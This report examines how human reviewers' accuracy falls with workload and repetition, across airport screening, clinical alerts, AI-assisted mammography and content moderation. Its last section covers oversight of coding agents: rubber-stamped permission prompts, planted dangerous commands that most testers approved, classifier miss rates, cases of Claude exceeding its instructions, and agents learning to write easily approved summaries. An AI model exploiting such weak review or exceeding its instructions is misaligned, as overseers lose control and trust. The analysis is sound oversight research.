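The sessions in that study lasted no more than 25 minutes, because European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), an airport let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. Both groups detected about 86% of the test items. In the group with longer sessions, detection declined over time only when the pace was high. Buser and colleagues also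 describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a steeper decline, again only at a faster pace. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, by which time misses had roughly doubled.

This pattern supports models in which pace matters more than the total number of cases. But the studies measured pace by how many images screeners processed, which depends partly on how long they search each image. A screener who stops searching early will have both a high pace and a low detection rate, even when there is no queue. A fair test of the effect of pace would vary how fast the bags arrive.

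Screeners in the four-month study also examined images faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search as sessions went on. They may have become less willing to flag images, as the mammogram readers did. But the records don't show which of the searched bags were harmless, so the team couldn't tell whether the screeners' ability had also declined.

Tiredness from night work had a different effect. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues examined about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners. Detection was no worse on night shifts than on standard morning shifts, but false alarms were 0.3 percentage points higher. These screeners often worked several night shifts in a row, so they may have partly adapted to them.

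### Clinical alerts

The software that doctors use for patient records often interrupts them with reminders or drug warnings. Doctors can accept or dismiss these in a second, as users can with a software agent's approval prompts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts.

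Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for why clinicians disregard alerts, too much information at once and habituation to the same alert over time. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, with about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

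Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was about 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, though neither number measures how rushed a particular visit was.

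Repeated reminders may lead clinicians to ignore them, and ignoring reminders may also lead to more repeats, because an ignored reminder can reappear when the patient returns. When a clinician had overridden a reminder the first time, later repeats for that patient were also overridden 88% of the time.

The acceptance rate can fall without decisions getting worse. Suppose a clinician receives 100 alerts, 30 of them useful, and accepts exactly those 30. The hospital then adds another 100 alerts, only five of them useful, and the clinician accepts those five as well. The acceptance rate falls from 30% to 17.5%, although the clinician has made no mistakes. Loosening a deferral threshold has the same effect.

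Clinicians may also know something the software doesn't, such as that the patient has already had a flu vaccination elsewhere. Bad timing is another reason for dismissing alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

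A fall in the override rate can also be mistaken for improved attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after managers removed irrelevant alerts. If half the alerts were irrelevant and pharmacists had overridden all of those, removing them would produce exactly this fall even if they paid no more attention to the rest.

Better evidence requires judging whether each override was right. In one study that Ancker and colleagues describe, experts reviewed patients' charts and identified inappropriate overrides of drug interaction warnings. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This suggests that unimportant alerts can cause errors, though the study was small.

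Evidence of habituation over time is mixed. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow month by month, and one of them showed an early peak followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, and it becomes less useful as the season goes on. Elsewhere, doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Neither result shows whether doctors had stopped reading alerts they should have acted on.

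### Which effects a different threshold would change

How much a stricter deferral threshold helps depends on why the reviewers were making mistakes.

If reviewers have too little time per case, deferring fewer cases helps directly, as long as the operator doesn't also cut staff. In the four-band example, deferring 1,000 cases a day instead of 2,000 would double the time for each, as would doubling the number of reviewers.

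Tiredness depends more on the rota than on the deferral threshold. However many cases the system defers, a radiologist on a 12-hour shift still works the last two hours, when errors peaked in the study of remote radiologists. Fewer cases may make those hours less demanding, but shorter shifts and longer rest would address the cause.

Adding staff would reduce habituation less than a stricter threshold would, as with the prevalence effect, because each reviewer would still see the same share of unimportant prompts. Not repeating questions the reviewer has already answered would also reduce that share.

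A stricter threshold also makes real targets more common in the queue, which tends to make reviewers more willing to say yes. The threshold may not prevent the drift that mammogram readers showed within a session, and an operator might not want to prevent it. The drift is useful if it mainly removes false alarms, as it seems to have done in England, but harmful if each missed target is far worse than many unnecessary checks. An operator has to count both kinds of error to recognise the drift. If misses rise while false alarms fall, reviewers may simply have become stricter, but if both rise, reviewers are finding it harder to tell the cases apart.

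## Trials and programme data from breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes have tested software that takes over part of the radiologists' reading, in studies covering hundreds of thousands of women. These studies count the cancers found, the readings saved and the healthy women called back for tests, so they come closer than laboratory experiments to measuring the benefit of deferral.

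### Double reading and three ways to reduce it

Most European programmes, like Germany's and Norway's, have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more radiologists make the final decision, often in a consensus meeting. Some of the British and Hungarian centres in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) also arbitrated cases where both readers wanted to call the woman back. In Norway, a case goes to consensus if either radiologist rates it as anything but negative. Of every 1,000 women screened there in 2024, about 72 had their mammograms discussed at consensus, 32 came back for more tests and 6 had cancer, according to Hovda and colleagues.

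Sharma and colleagues cite estimates that a second reader raises the number of cancers found by 6% to 15%. But nearly all second readings only confirm that a normal mammogram is normal. Software can take over some of this work in three ways.

Screening software can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, with arbitration when the software and the remaining radiologist disagree. It can also sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist reads the lower-risk ones and two read the others. In a third arrangement, called decision referral, the software clears the least suspicious mammograms and sends the rest to radiologists. Some versions of decision referral also call back the women with the highest scores without waiting for a radiologist to read their mammograms.

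Strictly speaking, software defers cases only if it clears some mammograms without anyone reading them and passes the rest to radiologists. Under the other arrangements a person reads every case, but the results are still useful evidence because the software's threshold determines how much work reaches the radiologists.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only after looking at the mammogram themselves.

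Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the comparison group, a reduction of 44%. These totals are consistent with counting each consensus meeting as two readings. The AI group had only slightly more consensus meetings than the comparison group (2,023 versus 1,958), so the saving doesn't depend much on how long the meetings take. If each consensus reading took four times as long as an ordinary one, the saving would still be about 40%.

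Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group, an increase of 29%. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. In the team's earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the increase in detection was about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the software, although chance could also explain the change.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers the readers missed and cancers that were not yet visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, or 12% fewer, with a confidence interval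 from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out a 20% increase.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of all these cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening without it (sensitivity). Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity).

The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while the rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (82 compared with 93). Two random groups of the same size should have similar numbers of cancers, but the AI group had about 65 more diagnosed in total. The comparison group probably had some cancers that would come to light later, and some of the extra cancers found in the AI group might never have caused harm. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones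 that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

MASAI therefore gives good evidence that this arrangement, at this threshold, is at least about as safe as double reading, but much less evidence about why. One radiologist instead of two read most women's scans, but that radiologist also saw a risk score and, for the riskier cases, marks on the image. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores deliberately, hoping to benefit from the prevalence effect. Knowing that cancer is rare among low scores and common among high ones should help a radiologist raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second.

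Radiologists were instructed to call back every woman whose score from the software was in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back 39% of these women.

The trial also can't show whether a lighter workload makes radiologists more accurate. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If reading fewer mammograms overall left them fresher, both groups of women would have benefited.

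Results are similar in Denmark, where one region uses AI routinely. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, call-backs fell by about a fifth and the reading workload fell by a third. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

### Leaving normal mammograms unread

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used the AI viewer to read all the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their older software for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images together. As a result, the AI group had more easy cases: 59.4% of its mammograms were tagged as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other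 group.

The team corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of cases that radiologists read both with and without AI. After the correction, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 18%, compared with about 8% before the correction. The team's other statistical checks produced results similar to the corrected one, but because the correction more than doubled the increase, the finding is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

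When radiologists in the AI group cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to reconsider. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, 56.7% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and call-backs would have been 15% lower. The higher detection would have come from the alerts, which radiologists would still have had on the rest, and not from leaving mammograms unread. Most of the fall in call-backs would have come from leaving mammograms unread, since call-backs were only 2.5% lower than without AI when radiologists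 read every mammogram. It is fairer to judge the threshold against the same software with every mammogram read. Compared with that, leaving those tagged as normal unread would miss the 20 cancers, or 1.2% of those found in the AI group, and avoid nearly 1,900 false alarms.

Average reading times are more useful than the medians given earlier for calculating total workload. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds to read any other. If both readers took that long, they spent about 168 hours reading for each of the 20 cancers found among the mammograms tagged as normal, and about two and a half hours for each cancer found among the rest.

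By the same averages, leaving 56.7% of mammograms unread would cut reading time by only about 43%, because those mammograms are quicker to read than the rest. The average time per reading would rise from 51 to 67 seconds, so a radiologist who kept to the same number of readings a day would spend almost a third more time reading.

These times are available only for radiologists using the AI viewer. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe them as a fall in reading time from 67 to 39 seconds, but the two figures are for harder and easier cases within the AI group. The study did not measure whether AI made reading faster.

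The 20 cancers may also understate how many the software missed, because radiologists may look less carefully at mammograms tagged "normal". In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms with the same tag, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. This difference could be due to automation bias, but the numbers are small and the radiologists had chosen which cases to read with AI. They also called back a slightly larger share of women with this tag in the AI group, which is evidence against less careful reading. Data on interval cancers will be better evidence, but Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have that follow-up.

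A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot came closer to testing deferral directly. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*, the software classified examinations that scored 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read those that scored 8 to 10 with the software's help. All 31,301 women had an ordinary double reading in parallel, so none depended on the software alone. The trial's abstract, on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, reports that workload fell by 63.6%. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers but called back nearly 15% more women.

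Examinations cleared unread can't add to the number of cancers found, so the increase must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the software's help. As in Germany, total detection can rise even if the software clears some examinations with cancers that radiologists would have found. A programme could use the software to help radiologists and still have them read every examination, so the number of cancers lost through clearing is what matters when choosing the threshold.

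### When the saved work returns as arbitration

Replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with software halves the initial readings radiologists do, but it can create more disagreements. Sharma and colleagues simulated this with 275,900 past mammograms from seven sites in Britain and Hungary, by combining the first reader's recorded opinion with the software's. The share of cases sent to arbitration to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. At the British sites, the software wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women, compared with 3% to 5% for the first reader, and most of those extra flags led to disagreements.

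Suppose an arbitration takes k times as long as one reading. The average work per case, measured in readings, is then

2 + 0.033k with two radiologists, and 1 + 0.123k with one radiologist and the software.

| Time per arbitration, in readings (k) | Work per case, two radiologists | Work per case, one radiologist and software | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.12 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 1.49 | 30.0% |
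| 8 | 2.26 | 1.98 | 12% |

The software saves one reading per case but adds arbitration to 9% of cases. The arbitration adds the equivalent of 0.09 readings per case if each arbitration takes as long as one reading, and 0.36 if it takes four times as long. Sharma and colleagues give the savings under both assumptions. The saving would disappear if an arbitration took about 11 times as long as a reading.

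A value of 8 is plausible, because a consensus discussion takes about as much of radiologists' time as eight average readings, based on the Norwegian times given earlier.

However, the extra arbitrations may be quicker than the usual ones. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports how long such cases took in GEMINI, an evaluation in north-east Scotland. Radiologists double-read the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing the software's opinion. They then reviewed 1,345 cases that the software had flagged but they had not called back. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of these and a minute or less on 90%. Often they could see that the suspicious area had looked the same on an earlier mammogram.

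In the British and Hungarian simulation, if each extra arbitration (9% of cases) took only as long as a reading, and each of the original arbitrations (3.3% of cases) took four times as long as a reading, the saving would be about 43% instead of 30%.

A quick review may still be wrong. Radiologists called back 55 women after the 1,345 reviews, and 11 of them had cancer. Three of those cancers were among the 848 cases reviewed in 30 seconds or less. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the reviewers dismissed, because the women had not had three years of follow-up.

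The amount of arbitration also depends on where the programme sets the software's threshold. Across the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, with about a million mammograms, the change in arbitration ranged from a fall of 29% to a rise of 305%. The 29% fall came from a Turkish simulation in which software cleared low-risk mammograms and automatically recalled high-risk women. The 305% rise came from an Australian simulation in which software replaced a reader, but the rise was 113% with a threshold that flagged fewer women. Replacing a reader does not always increase arbitration, which fell by 21% in a Swedish trial that did so.

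In their review, Sossavi and colleagues conclude that sorting or clearing mammograms saves work without moving it to arbitration, while replacing a reader may just move it there. The evidence on arbitration after sorting or clearing is limited, because only three of the six arrangements that did either had figures for it. Detection was similar to double reading partly because, as Sossavi and colleagues note, these studies set their thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity.

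### How much time a programme would save

GEMINI used its live results and simulations to compare 17 arrangements. In the main one, software replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that the woman did not need more tests. Radiologists also reviewed the 1,345 flagged cases. This arrangement would find 10.4% more cancers than double reading and call back about the same number of women. It would cut readings by 31% if one radiologist reviewed each flagged case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. Each additional reviewer adds 1,345 readings, about 6% of the 21,778 needed for double reading.

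Those savings apply only to women whose mammograms the software could process. The software excluded about a tenth of the examinations it received, and an old coding error kept it from receiving the images of another 4,992 women. If radiologists had double-read all of these examinations, the saving across the programme would have been about 20% instead of 31%. A programme that cuts its staff in line with the 31% figure would have too few readers on days when the software fails.

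Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms in Norway takes 6.5 person-years of work annually, so replacing one reader with software would save about 3.3. That is only 4.5% of the working time of radiologists at the country's breast centres, who also examine women with symptoms and carry out follow-up tests. They did not consider leaving mammograms without a human reader, partly because they understand European law to require human oversight.

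Consensus meetings take another 2.9 person-years on the team's deliberately generous assumptions, and follow-up tests take about 6.3. If the share of cases sent to consensus rose by nine percentage points, as the share sent to arbitration did in the British and Hungarian simulation, the meetings would take about 3.7 more person-years and cancel the saving. An increase in call-backs from 3.2% of women to about 4.9% would also cancel it, because each call-back takes a radiologist about an hour.

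This extra work may be worth doing if it finds more cancers. Hovda and colleagues suggest that better detection, rather than saved time, might be the main benefit of AI in screening. But if a programme short of radiologists chooses its threshold to raise the detection rate, it can't also count on the full saving in readings.

### Comparing one threshold with another

MASAI tested a single threshold for adding a second reader, so it can't show whether double reading should also cover mammograms that scored 9, or only the highest-scoring 1%. Simulations can compare thresholds more easily. Sossavi and colleagues include a Danish simulation with 257,671 mammograms, in which software replaced a reader at two settings. The more sensitive setting found about 100 more cancers but also led to about 2,800 more arbitrations and 1,700 more call-backs. Many programmes would accept fewer than 30 extra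 arbitrations for each extra cancer.

GEMINI gives a rougher estimate for its additional reviews. A stricter threshold would have reduced the extra workload from 6% to 4% and missed one of the 11 cancers. The few hundred reviews it would have avoided found one cancer, compared with an average of one per 122 across all the additional reviews. This fits the diminishing returns that the mathematical models predict, though one cancer is far too few to set a threshold.

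A threshold chosen from old data may also flag a different share of mammograms in use. In MASAI, the makers had calibrated the software to give about 10% of mammograms a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one. In Scotland, the software flagged 14.6% of mammograms at a threshold that had flagged 13.0% in earlier data from the same site, possibly because the software on the mammography machines had changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's software at 12 British sites, where the threshold needed recalibrating because of a similar shift. A small change in the share of cases flagged can matter a great deal to a team already near capacity.

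A more basic limitation of the simulations is that they reuse decisions radiologists made under their old workload. De Vries and colleagues state that their simulation assumes that changes in workload do not affect readers' performance. Sharma and colleagues assume that an arbitrator would have made the same decision if the disagreement had come from the software instead of a colleague. For cases that never went to arbitration, they used the second reader's opinion, which always agreed with the first reader's. Disagreement from the software could therefore never change the outcome of these cases, and only 27 of the 111 interval cancers it flagged counted as found. Real arbitrators might have recognised more of these cancers, but they might also have grown used to dismissing cases flagged only by the software, since most were false alarms.

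A modest change in radiologists' accuracy could alter the conclusions. GEMINI's main arrangement would find 117 cancers instead of 106, so the gain would disappear if the new pattern of work made radiologists find 9% fewer cancers. Nobody knows whether their accuracy would rise or fall. They would read fewer mammograms, but if the software cleared the easy ones, each remaining case would take more effort and a larger share would contain cancer.

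It is difficult to measure directly how many cancers are missed when mammograms tagged as normal go unread. Suppose a trial randomly assigned women either to have every mammogram read or to have those tagged as normal left unread, and that the true loss was 1.2% of cancers, as in the German calculation. The trial would need about 17 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss from the number of cancers found.

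The Spanish design needs far fewer women because every examination goes through both strategies, and researchers can count the cancers that only one of them finds. But radiologists then read every examination, so their workload doesn't fall. Such a trial can measure how many cancers a threshold misses, but not how well radiologists would read if the threshold removed the easy cases. To test that, researchers would have to randomise radiologists' sessions to different numbers of mammograms and different shares of difficult ones, as the English reading-order trial randomised batches.

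## Operating records from content moderation and software agents

Companies that moderate posts or supervise software agents have records of millions of real decisions. These records can show how many cases reviewers handled, how long the cases waited and how often a person overruled the machine. But a company usually knows whether a decision was right only if somebody reviewed it. Cancer screening programmes, by contrast, eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, because doctors diagnose them later.

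As a result, errors can seem to rise or fall when only the amount of checking has changed. Suppose software wrongly removes 1,000 posts a month, and reviewers who handle appeals find 200 of them. If half the reviewers leave and the rest find 100, recorded errors fall by half, although the software is no more accurate than before.

One remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases that software decided alone. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) simulated a version of this at Facebook, with people checking some of the borderline posts that software had flagged. The more posts they checked, the fewer stayed misclassified, but checking took time that reviewers also needed for their queues. Relying on one person's check also means treating that person's answer as the truth. Facebook has a statistical tool that combines several reviewers' decisions and estimates how often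 each reviewer is wrong.

### How Facebook routes posts to reviewers

A post enters Facebook's review system when a user reports it or software flags it. Makhijani and colleagues call each entry a job. Two reports of the same post can create two jobs, so a count of jobs can overstate the number of posts. A report about a whole page can create a job for each of several posts.

Each job joins a queue of similar ones, such as suspected hate speech from one region. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that matches their language and skills and gives them the most urgent job in it. They can clear the post, take action against it or pass it to a colleague. A review takes from a few seconds to many minutes. Urgency can depend on how many people are likely to see the post, so the order of the queue changes as posts spread.

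The team built a simulator because the standard queueing formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and Facebook had neither. In one example, managers consider giving the reviewers in Texas an extra queue. Their work would rise from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision would rise from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). The extra queue adds only 3% more work, but it cuts spare time from 59 hours to 7, and delays rise steeply near full capacity, as queueing theory predicts.

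The simulator replays past jobs with the review times and correct labels already attached. It can therefore estimate delays, but it can't show whether reviewers would make more mistakes at the higher workload.

Makhijani and colleagues also compared two ways of sharing reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C, where most of the valuable work was in A and C. Under a strict order, reviewers finished A before starting B, and B before C. Under a split, 60% of their jobs came from A and C together and 40% from B. The strict order did better when reviewers were scarce because nearly all of them worked on A. With more reviewers, the split did better because some of them reached C.

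At Facebook, the same person may work on several queues, so extra posts in one can delay the others. This makes the effect of workload harder to measure by sending more posts to some queues and comparing them with the rest.

### Moderators sent home in spring 2020

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic forced platforms to send many moderators home. This created a natural experiment because it cut review capacity for reasons unrelated to how well moderation was working, but several other things changed at the same time.

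YouTube normally uses software to find potentially harmful videos and sends them to people for a decision. MyJoyOnline reported that it considered either limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle or casting "a wider net" and accepting more wrongful removals. YouTube chose the wider net, in effect deferring fewer cases and letting software remove videos that would otherwise have waited for a person. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* give the totals for the quarters before and after the change.

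| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | about 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% |

These figures leave the software's error rate almost unknown. Reviewers confirmed that 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were wrong, but the owners of about 97% of the videos never appealed. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly removed more than 5 million videos. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

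More people were at home making videos, and according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, YouTube would not say how many more they had uploaded. Extra uploads could explain some of the rise in removals and appeals. They are less likely to explain the doubling in the share of appeals that succeeded, which is the best sign in these records that removals had become less accurate. Screen Rant reported that YouTube also assigned more staff to appeals, so some reinstatements may have come sooner than they would have before.

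Facebook also relied more on software, but it took less action in some categories. It used technology to prioritize the potentially most harmful posts, according to Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. It still acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, and on fewer Instagram posts that sexually exploited children. Reviewers could not look at such graphic material at home, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), so the company brought a small number of them back to the office.

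Facebook acted on 1.7 million suicide and self-injury posts in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* gives a figure of 5 million for the last quarter of 2019. Most of the fall therefore came between that quarter and the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work for at least two of the three months. Their absence during the Covid-19 shutdowns may explain the later fall, but not most of the earlier one.

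The number of posts removed also depends on how many people publish. A better measure of harm is prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) puts the prevalence of suicide and self-injury posts at under 0.05% in the second quarter, but that figure would not reveal a doubling from 0.02% to 0.04%. The Next Web (2020) reported that Facebook couldn't calculate prevalence for violent and graphic posts because it had concentrated on removing harmful content. A company short of reviewers may lose the ability to measure harm as well as to prevent it.

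The record of wrongful removals also became less complete. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content in the first quarter and more than 380,000 in the second. Users appealed about 8,100 of the first-quarter removals but none from the second quarter, because Instagram had stopped taking appeals. Most reinstatements normally result from appeals, so a count of reinstated posts would have suggested that the software had become almost perfect.

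Less information is available about the recovery. Makhijani and colleagues cite 22.5 million actions in the second quarter of 2020 and 22.1 million against hate speech in the third, when Facebook found about 95% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Because software can find a post without deciding what to do with it, the 95% does not measure the software's coverage. The same is true of YouTube, where software first detected 95% of the problematic videos that the company removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The totals are also subject to revision. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists changes in February 2021 to figures for several categories, including suicide and self-injury.

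People still do much of this work. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* describes reviewers who check flagged videos 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Review capacity can't be calculated from those hours or the number of employees alone. Makhijani and colleagues found that productive time often differs from paid time, and they estimate productive time partly from periods without mouse or keyboard activity.

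### Approval prompts for software agents

Reviewers of software agents produce similar records, because the program can log their answer each time an agent asks for permission. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 post put the figure at 97%.

Careful users can still have a high approval rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a user rejects only that one, the approval rate is 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual actions. But a user may reject a harmless plan because they want something else, so the higher rejection rate could also reflect a difference in what users are judging.

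Planting a known danger is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The automated check that Anthropic now uses in place of most approval prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected.

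The testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is unusually direct evidence that reviewers get worse as they see more cases, but it compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. The study supported a change that Anthropic wanted to make, as users who saw fewer prompts also produced more code.

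Many users had already reduced the prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, often one that allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A rule that defers everything can therefore lead people to avoid review altogether.

Anthropic's replacement for these prompts sorts actions in stages. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier whose fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions and reduces false alarms to 0.4%. However, it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be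 anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate and an 89% detection rate, the classifier would flag about 40 harmless actions and 9 dangerous ones. If the program deferred only these 49 to the user, nearly one prompt in five would involve a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 if it asked about every action. Users would probably pay more attention. But if they still caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they reviewed, they would approve about eight of the nine. In auto mode, the classifier blocks flagged actions itself instead of deferring them to the user.

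Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage will be lower even if that mode prevents no more harm. Users also chose the mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

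Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that supervising agents not only tires people but also wears away the attention and skill that supervision needs. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow, so the person approves more and does less of the work. This makes them less able to recognise mistakes. If developers then count those approvals as successes when they train the next agent, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

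To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper replies that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent requires them to authorise a sequence of actions as it happens. The paper also argues that better explanations would not solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that is already running short.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. The evidence that people approve prompts without reading them is stronger than the evidence that doing so causes a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for skill loss comes largely from self-reports and from research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Nobody has measured the possible effect on training.

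Some of their remedies don't depend on the answer to that question. They recommend grouping related actions for review, giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and ensuring that nobody reviews work they benefit from approving. They suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. That pattern can also reflect justified trust, so planting errors for reviewers to catch would be a useful second check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

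### Missed defects and the amount of review an agent needs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person might have acted on it. The paper cites two results on human review, but its summary leaves out some of the original findings.

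In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite containing a defect in two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the team had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

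Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. This explanation fits 29 of the 43 misses, in which participants did nothing more specific. In another five they tested for the wrong problem, in five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it. Prompting people to check more would help only some of them, because others needed to know what to test or how to read the result.

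A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, a system that occasionally defers a case might keep reviewers alert for the next few cases but not for a whole day.

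Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Several said they had started to expect traps. Two thirds of the agent's solutions contained a defect, far more than most developers would accept from a tool, so people may be less suspicious in everyday work and miss more defects.

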